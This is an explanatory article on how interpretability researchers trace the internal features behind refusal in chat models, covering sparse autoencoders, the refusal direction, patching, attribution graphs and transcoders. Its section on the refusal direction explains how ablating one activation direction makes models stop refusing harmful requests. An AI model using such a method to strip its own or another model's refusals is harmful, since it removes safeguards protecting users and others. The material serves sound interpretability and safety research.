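# How earlier features feed the features that drive refusal in language models

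## What are features, and where does refusal sit inside a model?

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model (a language model trained to follow instructions) declines a request. Developers instil it through further training on examples and human feedback, not by programming in a list of forbidden requests, so whatever separates the requests a model answers from those it declines is somewhere in its learned weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for it by trying to reverse-engineer the neural network's computations. One approach is to break the model's internal activity into small units, called features, and study which features early in the computation cause the later ones that produce the refusal.

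*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of requests that differ in one word. A chat model replies to "List the steps required to build a bomb" with something like "I am sorry but". If the last word is "cake" instead, it replies "Here are the steps". The model's activations have to carry that difference somewhere between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply.

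### The residual stream

The architecture behind these models, the transformer, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Both add something to it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ on entering layer $l$, then

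$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only that position and the ones before it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A block reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Because the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, different blocks can use different parts of it. What one block writes stays there until another block removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some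 neurons and attention heads do this. *Talking Heads* documents two language models in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

The word that marks the bomb request as harmful comes at the end of the instruction. The chat template then adds a few formatting tokens to mark where the user's turn ends, and the first word of the reply depends on the vector at the last of these tokens. Because the formatting tokens are the same for the bomb and cake requests, any information at that position that distinguishes the two requests must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

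### From neurons to features

Single neurons are mostly a poor place to look for a concept such as a bomb. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects the early evidence, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which the neurons of a small language model each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

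A leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. It proposes that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. For example, suppose a network with two dimensions stores three features as arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, which a function that sets negative values to zero will remove. Two numbers can therefore hold three features without loss if only one is active at a time. When two features are active together at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only if features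 are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The paper showed that small networks trained on synthetic data do arrive at arrangements of this kind when the data are sparse enough, but it left open how far this carries over to large language models.

The residual stream poses a deeper problem than polysemantic neurons, because its coordinates have no special standing. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to mean anything. Some researchers still work with neurons inside the MLP blocks, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that circuits involve relatively few of them.

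The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a separate network that researchers train on recorded activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain:

$$f_i(x) = \sigma\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

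Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $c_i$ and $b$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that never goes below zero. $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature fires, and the decoder vector $v_i$ is its direction. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is what the dictionary (the full set of features) does not reconstruct. Training aims for an accurate reconstruction with few active features. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), it minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on active features.

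A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and its decoder vector determines what the feature then adds to the activation. The error term is also part of the activation that the rest of the model uses, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps it as a separate component to make the parts sum exactly to the activation. The training objective doesn't measure meaning. Labels such as "weapons" come later, usually from a person or another language model that looks at the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.

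Much of the work on refusal uses dictionaries that others have already trained. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters). They trained most of these on the base models, before any chat training, and Yeo and colleagues separately checked that such dictionaries still work on chat versions. The dictionary they used for Gemma 2 2B has about 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B has 8 times as many. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a successor called Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation.

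### Upstream, downstream and the test by intervention

One feature is upstream of another if its activation influences the other's, and the second is then downstream of the first. Within one pass through the model, the architecture allows a feature to influence only features in later layers, at the same token or later ones.

Meeting those conditions is weak evidence that a feature drives refusal. A feature that fires on requests for step-by-step instructions sits in an early layer and precedes the refusal of the bomb request, but it fires just as strongly on the cake request, so it can't by itself explain why the model treats the two differently. A feature for explosions in films might fire on "bomb" and not on "cake" and still have no effect, because no later block reads the part of the stream it occupies or because some block erases it first. The word "bomb" would then cause both the feature's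 activation and the refusal, without one causing the other. The stream also keeps what blocks have written, so dictionaries at two neighbouring layers can each contain a feature for the same unchanged vector. The earlier feature can then appear to drive the later one when both represent the same information.

Researchers tell these cases apart by intervening on the model's activations. Ablation removes one component of an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. Ablating a feature subtracts its contribution, $x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$, and keeps the error term in place. Ablating a direction with unit vector $\hat{r}$ removes the part of the activation along it, $x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$. Steering adds a direction or rescales a feature while the model runs. If a refusal feature stops activating when an earlier feature is ablated, the refusal feature depended on it in that prompt. If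 steering the earlier feature activates the refusal feature, the earlier feature can influence it, but may never do so on ordinary prompts. Either result needs a comparison with random features or directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction will disturb a model's output.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result on refusal came from interventions on a single direction, with no dictionary involved. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the residual stream while chat models processed harmful and harmless instructions, looking at the template tokens that follow the instruction. They then subtracted one average from the other:

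$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(p).$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each prompt, and the difference $r$ keeps what harmful requests share and harmless ones lack. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating $r$ made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

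Ablation does not seem to damage the models broadly, since their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. When another group repeated that measurement on Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8, so the intervention is selective but has some side effects. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof. They also cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does under intervention, and that it might equally represent something like "harm" or "danger".

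The result suggests that refusal happens in three stages. The model computes a signal from the prompt; this signal, which lies along the refusal direction, determines whether the model refuses; and later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. Almost all the evidence concerns the second stage. The projection of an activation onto $r$ is one number, and a request for a bomb and a request for a phishing email can raise it by the same amount for different reasons. The averaging that made the direction easy to find also removed information about those reasons. For the bomb request, the projection can show that the signal is high at the last template token, but not which features on the word "bomb" produced it or which others raised or lowered it along the way. Tracing connections between features is meant to explain the first stage, how the model computes the signal.

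### More than one direction

Later work has mostly complicated the middle stage. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found such regions, which they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They also found that ablating either of two refusal directions at right angles to each other weakened the other in later layers. The angle between directions at one layer is therefore a poor guide to whether they are causally independent further downstream, because the blocks in between can mix them. Under a stricter test, in which ablating one direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, they still found several refusal directions that affected refusal clearly more than random vectors did.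 The search used the same target responses for every direction, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, instead computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech and help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions differ a good deal, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but steering along them had much the same effect. On a test set of 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal, each direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts that called for refusal and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The wording varied, with some directions producing moral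 objections and others a terse statement of confusion. The refusal rates are surely similar partly because of a ceiling effect, since directions that make the model refuse nearly every prompt have little room left to differ. The directions for incomplete or unsupported requests did approach the ceiling a little more slowly.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal better, since models without the direction for safety refusals still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues found that a small core of dictionary features recurs across all 11 kinds, while many others are specific to particular topics or styles. Steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. A weighted sum of the refusal-related features also came close to each direction, with average cosine similarities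 between about 0.85 and 0.97, so directions that look distinct may be different mixtures of largely the same features. *EmoRSS* (2026), which studies needless refusals triggered by emotional wording, likewise replaces the single direction with a subspace spanned by several decoder vectors. Joad and colleagues studied three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

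The refusal direction is still a convenient summary of the signal, but a search for causes has reason to target a set of features rather than a single direction. The search also has to start earlier in the prompt, because Joad and colleagues read their features at the token just before the reply, where, by their own account, the features reflect the model's commitment to a response more than the input that led to it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found a direction for harmfulness in the instruction itself, separable from the direction for refusal on the tokens that follow.

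## How is the influence of an earlier feature on a later one measured?

To find the causes of refusal, researchers have to link features on the words of a request, such as "bomb", to refusal features on the template tokens that follow. They score these links in several ways, and the scores often disagree. The least demanding method compares two dictionaries without running the model, and the most demanding changes the earlier feature and measures the effect on the later one.

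### Matching features across layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked at which features in neighbouring layers fire together. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and used four measures to compare every feature in one layer with every feature in the next. Pearson correlation measures how closely two features' activations rise and fall together. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fired, and sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later one also fired.

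In one chain, each of the first six layers had a feature for panic, and the panic features in adjacent layers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Other features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless a layer 1 feature for Baltic places and another for place names were also active.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared directions instead. They took the decoder vector $v_t$ of a later feature and found its closest match in the dictionary at an earlier place $P$:

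$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \cos\big(v_t, v_k^{(P)}\big).$$

The method uses only the weights of the dictionaries, without any text, to score the three sources of a layer's output, which are the incoming residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. A high score for the incoming stream alone suggests that the feature was already there. If the attention or MLP block also scores high, that block probably processed the feature. If only a block scores high, it may have created the feature.

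Laptev and colleagues then tested the matches by intervention. They removed the best match from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the later feature switched off. It switched off far more often than when they removed a randomly chosen one of the five closest features, so the matches carry causal information.

The test is weaker evidence of influence when the match lies in the incoming residual stream, because both features may then represent the same unchanged vector. Removing that vector at one layer also removes it from the next, so the later feature switches off even if no block has computed anything. This is probably what happens in the panic chain. Balcells and colleagues think such features just pass along the residual stream. They note that none of their four measures can establish causation, and their ablation checks found only a weak relation between Pearson correlation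 and causal effect.

Similarity can also miss a link when a block does compute something. A weapons feature and a refusal feature represent different things, so if the model uses the first to produce the second, there is no reason to expect their decoder vectors to align. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) estimated how many such links similarity misses. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they looked for cases where a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a feature in the stream after the MLP block. They then ablated the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

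In 88.0 percent of the 38,125 strong effects, both earlier features had a cosine similarity to the target below 0.7. Matching features by cosine similarity would have missed 62.1 percent of the strong effects even with a threshold of 0.4. Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high. They occurred in 70.2 percent of candidates where the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5 percent of all candidates. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, both similarities were below 0.7 in a smaller share of the strong effects, 53.6 percent.

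Decoder similarity also only approximates an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one. Removing an earlier feature $u$ from the stream changes the input to a later feature $t$ by $f_u\,(e_t \cdot v_u)$, where $e_t$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Decoder similarity uses the later feature's decoder vector $v_t$ instead, and the two can differ. In the main experiment by Droste and colleagues, the MLP feature reaches the target by addition to the stream. Some of the strong effects at low similarity may therefore come from how the target dictionary encodes the stream rather than from further computation in the model. A smaller experiment measured effects that pass through the MLP block. Ablating the residual-stream feature strongly changed the MLP feature in 91.9 percent of 4,096 pairs, although the researchers had picked those pairs for their high ranking.

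### Activation patching

Anyone who intervenes on a feature has to decide what to put in its place. Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt. Yeo and colleagues explain it with the bomb and cake requests. They run the model on the cake request and store the activation of some component, $a_{\text{patch}}$. They then run it on the bomb request, overwrite the same component with the stored value and let the later layers recompute. With a metric $m$, such as the probability of "Here" minus the probability of "I" as the first word of the reply, the effect is

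$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the bomb request, and "do" marks a value the researcher sets by hand. A large positive result means that the component accounts for much of why the model refused this request and answered the other. The first word is only a proxy for refusal, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge, because a refusal is many words long. To measure one feature's influence on a later one, we can let $m$ be the later feature's activation.

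Patching in a feature's activation from the cake request measures how much the feature accounts for the difference between the two prompts, while setting it to zero measures what the feature contributes compared with its absence. For example, the feature for step-by-step instructions is equally active on both requests, so patching it changes nothing and its score is zero. Setting it to zero could change the reply a great deal, because the model may no longer represent that the user wants instructions. The replacement can also be the feature's average activation over a dataset.

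Patching measures the effect of actually changing a feature, so it needs no approximation for a given pair of prompts and a given metric. However, it takes a lot of compute, because each feature at each token needs its own run of the model, and a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features for one layer. Patching can also understate a feature's usual role if a backup feature takes over when the first one is removed.

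### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs by using a slope. The gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives the rate at which the metric changes when the activation moves a little, and multiplying it by the full change gives a linear estimate of the effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

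Two forward passes record the activations on the two prompts, and one backward pass yields the gradient for every component at once. For a dictionary feature, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = v_i \cdot \nabla_x m,$$

so the slope is the model's own gradient projected onto the feature's decoder vector. If the replacement value is zero, the estimated effect of ablating the feature is $-f_i\,(v_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and call the result activation times gradient, which serves as the feature's credit for the metric.

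A slope at one point can mislead when the metric bends on the way to the replacement value. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points along the path:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}.$$

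Each point needs its own backward pass. Features that do not depend on each other can share a pass, but features in successive layers need separate ones, so the compute required grows with both the number of points $N$ and the depth of the model.

A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose that a later feature $r$ depends on one earlier feature $u$ through

$$r = \max(0,\; 0.8u - 2).$$

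The later feature is inactive until $u$ passes 2.5, then rises with a slope of 0.8. The last three columns below show the credit each method assigns to $u$, relative to $u = 0$.

| $u$ | $r$ | Slope at $u$ | Activation times gradient | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $u = 4$, activation times gradient gives $u$ a score of 3.2, although $r$ is only 1.2. The score is too high because $r$ stops falling when it reaches zero at $u = 2.5$, while the linear estimate continues down to −2 at $u = 0$. Ablation gives the correct drop of 1.2. So does integrated gradients with very fine steps, because the slope is 0.8 on the last 1.5 units of the path and zero on the rest. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.96 if they include $u = 0$ and 1.28 if they include $u = 4$. If the second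 prompt only lowers $u$ from 4 to 3, $u$ stays above the threshold and attribution patching is exact.

The row for $u = 2$ shows a failure that all the methods share. The later feature needs an input of 2 to start firing, and $u$ supplies 1.6 of it, or 80 percent, yet every score is zero. A second feature $w$ with the same weight makes this contribution visible. If

$$r = \max(0,\; 0.8u + 0.8w - 2)$$

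and both earlier features are at 2, then $r$ is 1.2, and ablating either of them brings it down to zero. Each one gets a credit of 1.2 from ablation, so the credits add up to twice the activation they are meant to explain. Activation times gradient gives each feature 1.6. Integrated gradients, with both features moving up from zero together, gives each 0.6, which adds up correctly but differs from what happens when we remove one of them alone. For a refusal feature that fires only when a request is both about weapons and asks for instructions, no single number could serve as "the" contribution of either part.

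Such errors also occur in real models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* compared estimated and exact effects for dictionary features and error terms in Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and in the early layers of the residual stream. This can happen when the response has levelled off at the current activation, so the local slope is near zero even though removing the feature would matter. Integrated gradients with ten steps came much closer to the exact values.

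### Scoring features that are not active

Activation times gradient is always zero for a feature that doesn't fire on the prompt, since its activation is zero. That is appropriate if we want to explain what the model did. It is no help if we want to know which feature could have changed the outcome. For that purpose researchers leave out the activation and keep only the projected gradient,

$$g_i = v_i \cdot \nabla_x m,$$

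where $m$ can be the activation of a later feature or the projection of a later activation onto the refusal direction. A large positive $g_i$ means that adding a little of feature $i$ to the stream would raise $m$. In the example with two earlier features, suppose that $w$ is 4 and $u$ is 0. The later feature is then at 1.2, and activation times gradient gives $u$ no credit, but the gradient with respect to $u$ is still 0.8. Researchers studying refusal have used this score to find concepts that would tip a borderline request into a refusal.

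A feature with a high score of this kind may have played no part in the model's actual behaviour. The score is also accurate only for small changes, and turning on a feature at its usual strength may be a large change. When the later feature is inactive, the score is zero. At $u = 2$ in the first example, the gradient of $r$ is zero, so its projection onto any decoder vector is also zero. One remedy is to take the gradient of the quantity inside the maximum, $0.8u - 2$, which has a slope of 0.8 everywhere. The projection onto the refusal direction has no such cut-off itself, although the blocks between an early feature and that direction can still have flat regions.

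### Direct, indirect and total effects

An earlier feature can affect a later one directly, if its direction stays in the residual stream until the later feature's encoder reads it, or indirectly, if attention and MLP blocks in between turn it into something else that the later feature also responds to. The total effect is the change in the later feature when we ablate the earlier one and recompute everything in between. The direct effect is the change when we ablate the earlier feature but hold the components in between at their original values. The indirect effect is the part that passes through those components.

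Suppose a harm feature directly adds 3 to a refusal feature's activation. It also activates a third feature, which lowers the refusal feature's activation by 2. The direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is −2, and the total effect is 1. A researcher who measured only the total effect could conclude that the harm feature hardly matters, and one who measured only the direct effect would miss the suppression.

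The term "indirect effect" can be confusing because the formula for activation patching also uses it. There, it means the effect of switching from one prompt to the other that reaches the output through the patched component. This effect can include every route from the component onwards, so when the metric is a later feature, it corresponds to the total effect of the earlier feature on the later one.

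Researchers can separate the routes from an earlier feature to a later one by choosing where gradients flow in the backward pass. If they apply a stop-gradient to the outputs of the MLP blocks in between, which treats those outputs as constants, the gradient excludes the routes through those blocks. Attribution graphs also use direct effects.

### Building a circuit from features

Scores for single links become more useful when researchers assemble them into a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for one behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a procedure for doing this with dictionary features and tests it on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and the metric is the difference between the log probabilities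 of the two verb forms.

1. The researchers train sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. They write every activation as its features plus the error term, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but gives each feature a gradient of its own.
2. They run the model on both sentences of a pair and store all the feature activations and error terms, which become the nodes of the graph.
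3. They compute the gradient of the metric at each node and estimate the node's effect with attribution patching or integrated gradients. They keep the nodes whose estimated effect is larger in absolute size than a chosen threshold.
4. They score the edges between the nodes and apply a second threshold.

For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ in adjacent parts of the model, the score is

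$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

The last two factors estimate how much changing the prompt would shift $d$ through $u$, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in the output. An edge can therefore score low even if $u$ strongly affects $d$, because $d$ may have little effect on the choice of verb.

Edges from one layer's residual stream to the next need a correction, because some of the influence runs through attention and MLP nodes that already have edges of their own. The researchers replace the middle factor with

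$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_q \frac{\partial d}{\partial q}\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial u},$$

where $q$ ranges over the nodes in between. What remains is the part of the influence that no intermediate node explains.

When all the sentences follow one template, the researchers average the effects over many pairs and treat a feature at two token positions as two separate nodes. In mixed text, a given position has no fixed role, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging. Position matters for refusal because a harm feature on "bomb" could have a different effect from the same feature on the last template token, and adding over positions would hide that difference.

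### Testing the circuit

All these scores are estimates, so the finished circuit needs a test on the real model. The researchers set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average activation and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ a model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages. They also ran the opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit is complete, the behaviour should disappear.

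On Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few nodes eliminated the behaviour, but the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. These comparisons favour features somewhat, because the circuits include error terms, and each error term is a whole vector that can carry a lot of unexplained information. Removing the error terms of the residual stream made performance collapse. Faithfulness was measured only from layer 2 onwards, because components in earlier layers mostly handle specific words and would not be expected to carry over to new sentences.

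One circuit, examined by hand, handles sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms in general. A second route starts from the same detectors, but uses features that mark the clause's boundaries to carry this information to the clause's last word, where the model has to produce the verb. Over 85 percent of the features also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to handle the two constructions similarly.

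The account is plausible, but the circuit behind it explains only about a fifth of the model's performance on these sentences. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers set a high threshold, which left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. This is far lower than the headline result would suggest for a circuit of this size.

In a more practical test, the researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They traced a circuit of 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while agreement between its answers and the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Ablating the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender, instead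 of those chosen by human judgment, gave almost the same result.

### Do the links depend on the dictionary?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the earlier comparison with neurons, which used the arbitrary coordinates of block outputs and the residual stream. It repeats the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons from inside the MLP blocks. Circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

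The remaining gap came from the attribution method. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, and the researchers needed ten backward passes to compute them. They switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one fitted to the current prompt and takes the gradient of this simplified model in a single backward pass. They then tested the selected neurons in the original model, where about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness. The small circuits in Pythia-70M are therefore weak evidence that tracing causes requires a dictionary, though dictionary features may still be easier to label.

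In the same experiments, the researchers compared ways of scoring the edges between neurons. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept only the strongest edges, and tested the remaining circuit. Direct effects, computed with stop-gradients on the intervening MLP blocks, gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients, and about 100,000 edges were enough for a faithfulness above 80 percent. Total effects probably do worse because they count the same influence more than once, first on the edge between two distant neurons and again on the shorter edges between them.

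## How does an attribution graph trace a path from prompt to output?

An attribution graph shows, for one output, which tokens and features directly activated other features, and which of those directly raised or lowered the probability of the next word. Researchers read it backwards. For the bomb request, they would start at the word "I" that opens the refusal, find the refusal features that promoted it, then find the features that activated those, and continue until they reach the words of the request. Each step needs a definite value for the direct effect of one feature on another, which sparse autoencoders do not provide when an MLP block lies between the two features.

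### The MLP block between two features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trace the difficulty to the neurons inside the block. An SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons. A change in an earlier feature therefore shifts a great many neurons a little, and how each one responds depends on what else is in the prompt. If $u$ is the earlier feature, $d$ the later one and $y$ the output of the block between them, activation times gradient gives

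$$u\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} = u\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial u}.$$

The last factor changes from prompt to prompt as neurons switch on and off, so a score measured on the bomb request applies only to that request.

If patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish feature fires on other prompts while the later one stays inactive. Averaging the patching scores over many prompts gives a general tendency but hides how much the link mattered on any one prompt.

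A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the whole block. It takes the block's input $x$ and learns to predict the block's output from a few active features:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The only difference from a sparse autoencoder is the target, which is the block's output instead of its input. The nonlinearity has not disappeared, but it now sits inside the features, each of which has a single cut-off of its own. Between a feature $s$ in one layer and a feature $t$ in a later layer at the same token, only the residual stream's addition remains, so the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

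$$f_s\,(v_s \cdot e_t),$$

where $v_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$ and $e_t$ the encoder vector of $t$. The activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt, while the dot product is fixed once training ends. For two SAE features, the same product leaves out whatever the MLP blocks in between do. With a transcoder at every layer, those blocks consist of features as well, and their share of the influence appears as further links.

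In the refusal case the two features usually sit on different tokens, so attention has to carry the signal. An attention head reads the vector at an earlier token, transforms it with a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, multiplies it by an attention weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the stream at the later token. The contribution of $s$ through that head is then

$$f_s\,\alpha\,(e_t \cdot W_{OV}\,v_s).$$

Suppose a harm feature on "bomb" has an activation of 6, a head at the last template token gives "bomb" an attention weight of 0.25, and the dot product is 2. The harm feature then adds 6 × 0.25 × 2 = 3 to the input of a refusal feature at that token. Dunefsky and colleagues trace a path by starting from one feature, keeping its largest contributors, and repeating the procedure on each.

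Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. The researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small and came from one layer, and the researchers did the judging themselves. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did for a given number of active features.

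### Cross-layer transcoders

A separate transcoder at each layer tends to produce chains of near-duplicates, like the panic features in GPT-2 small. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{(l)}$ is the stream at layer $l$ and $y^{(l)}$ the true output of the MLP block there, then

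$$f^{(l)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}\,x^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)}\, f^{(k)}.$$

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold and then lets the input through unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \big\|\hat{y}^{(l)} - y^{(l)}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^{(l)}\|\,f_i^{(l)}\big),$$

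where $w_i^{(l)}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the sparsity penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features, and a feature that already fires strongly pays little for firing more. Including the length of the decoder vectors stops the network from escaping the penalty with tiny activations and huge decoders.

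The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and of 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. The research model's largest dictionary had about 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. Haiku's largest dictionary had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7 percent, which left a substantial part of the model's MLP outputs unexplained.

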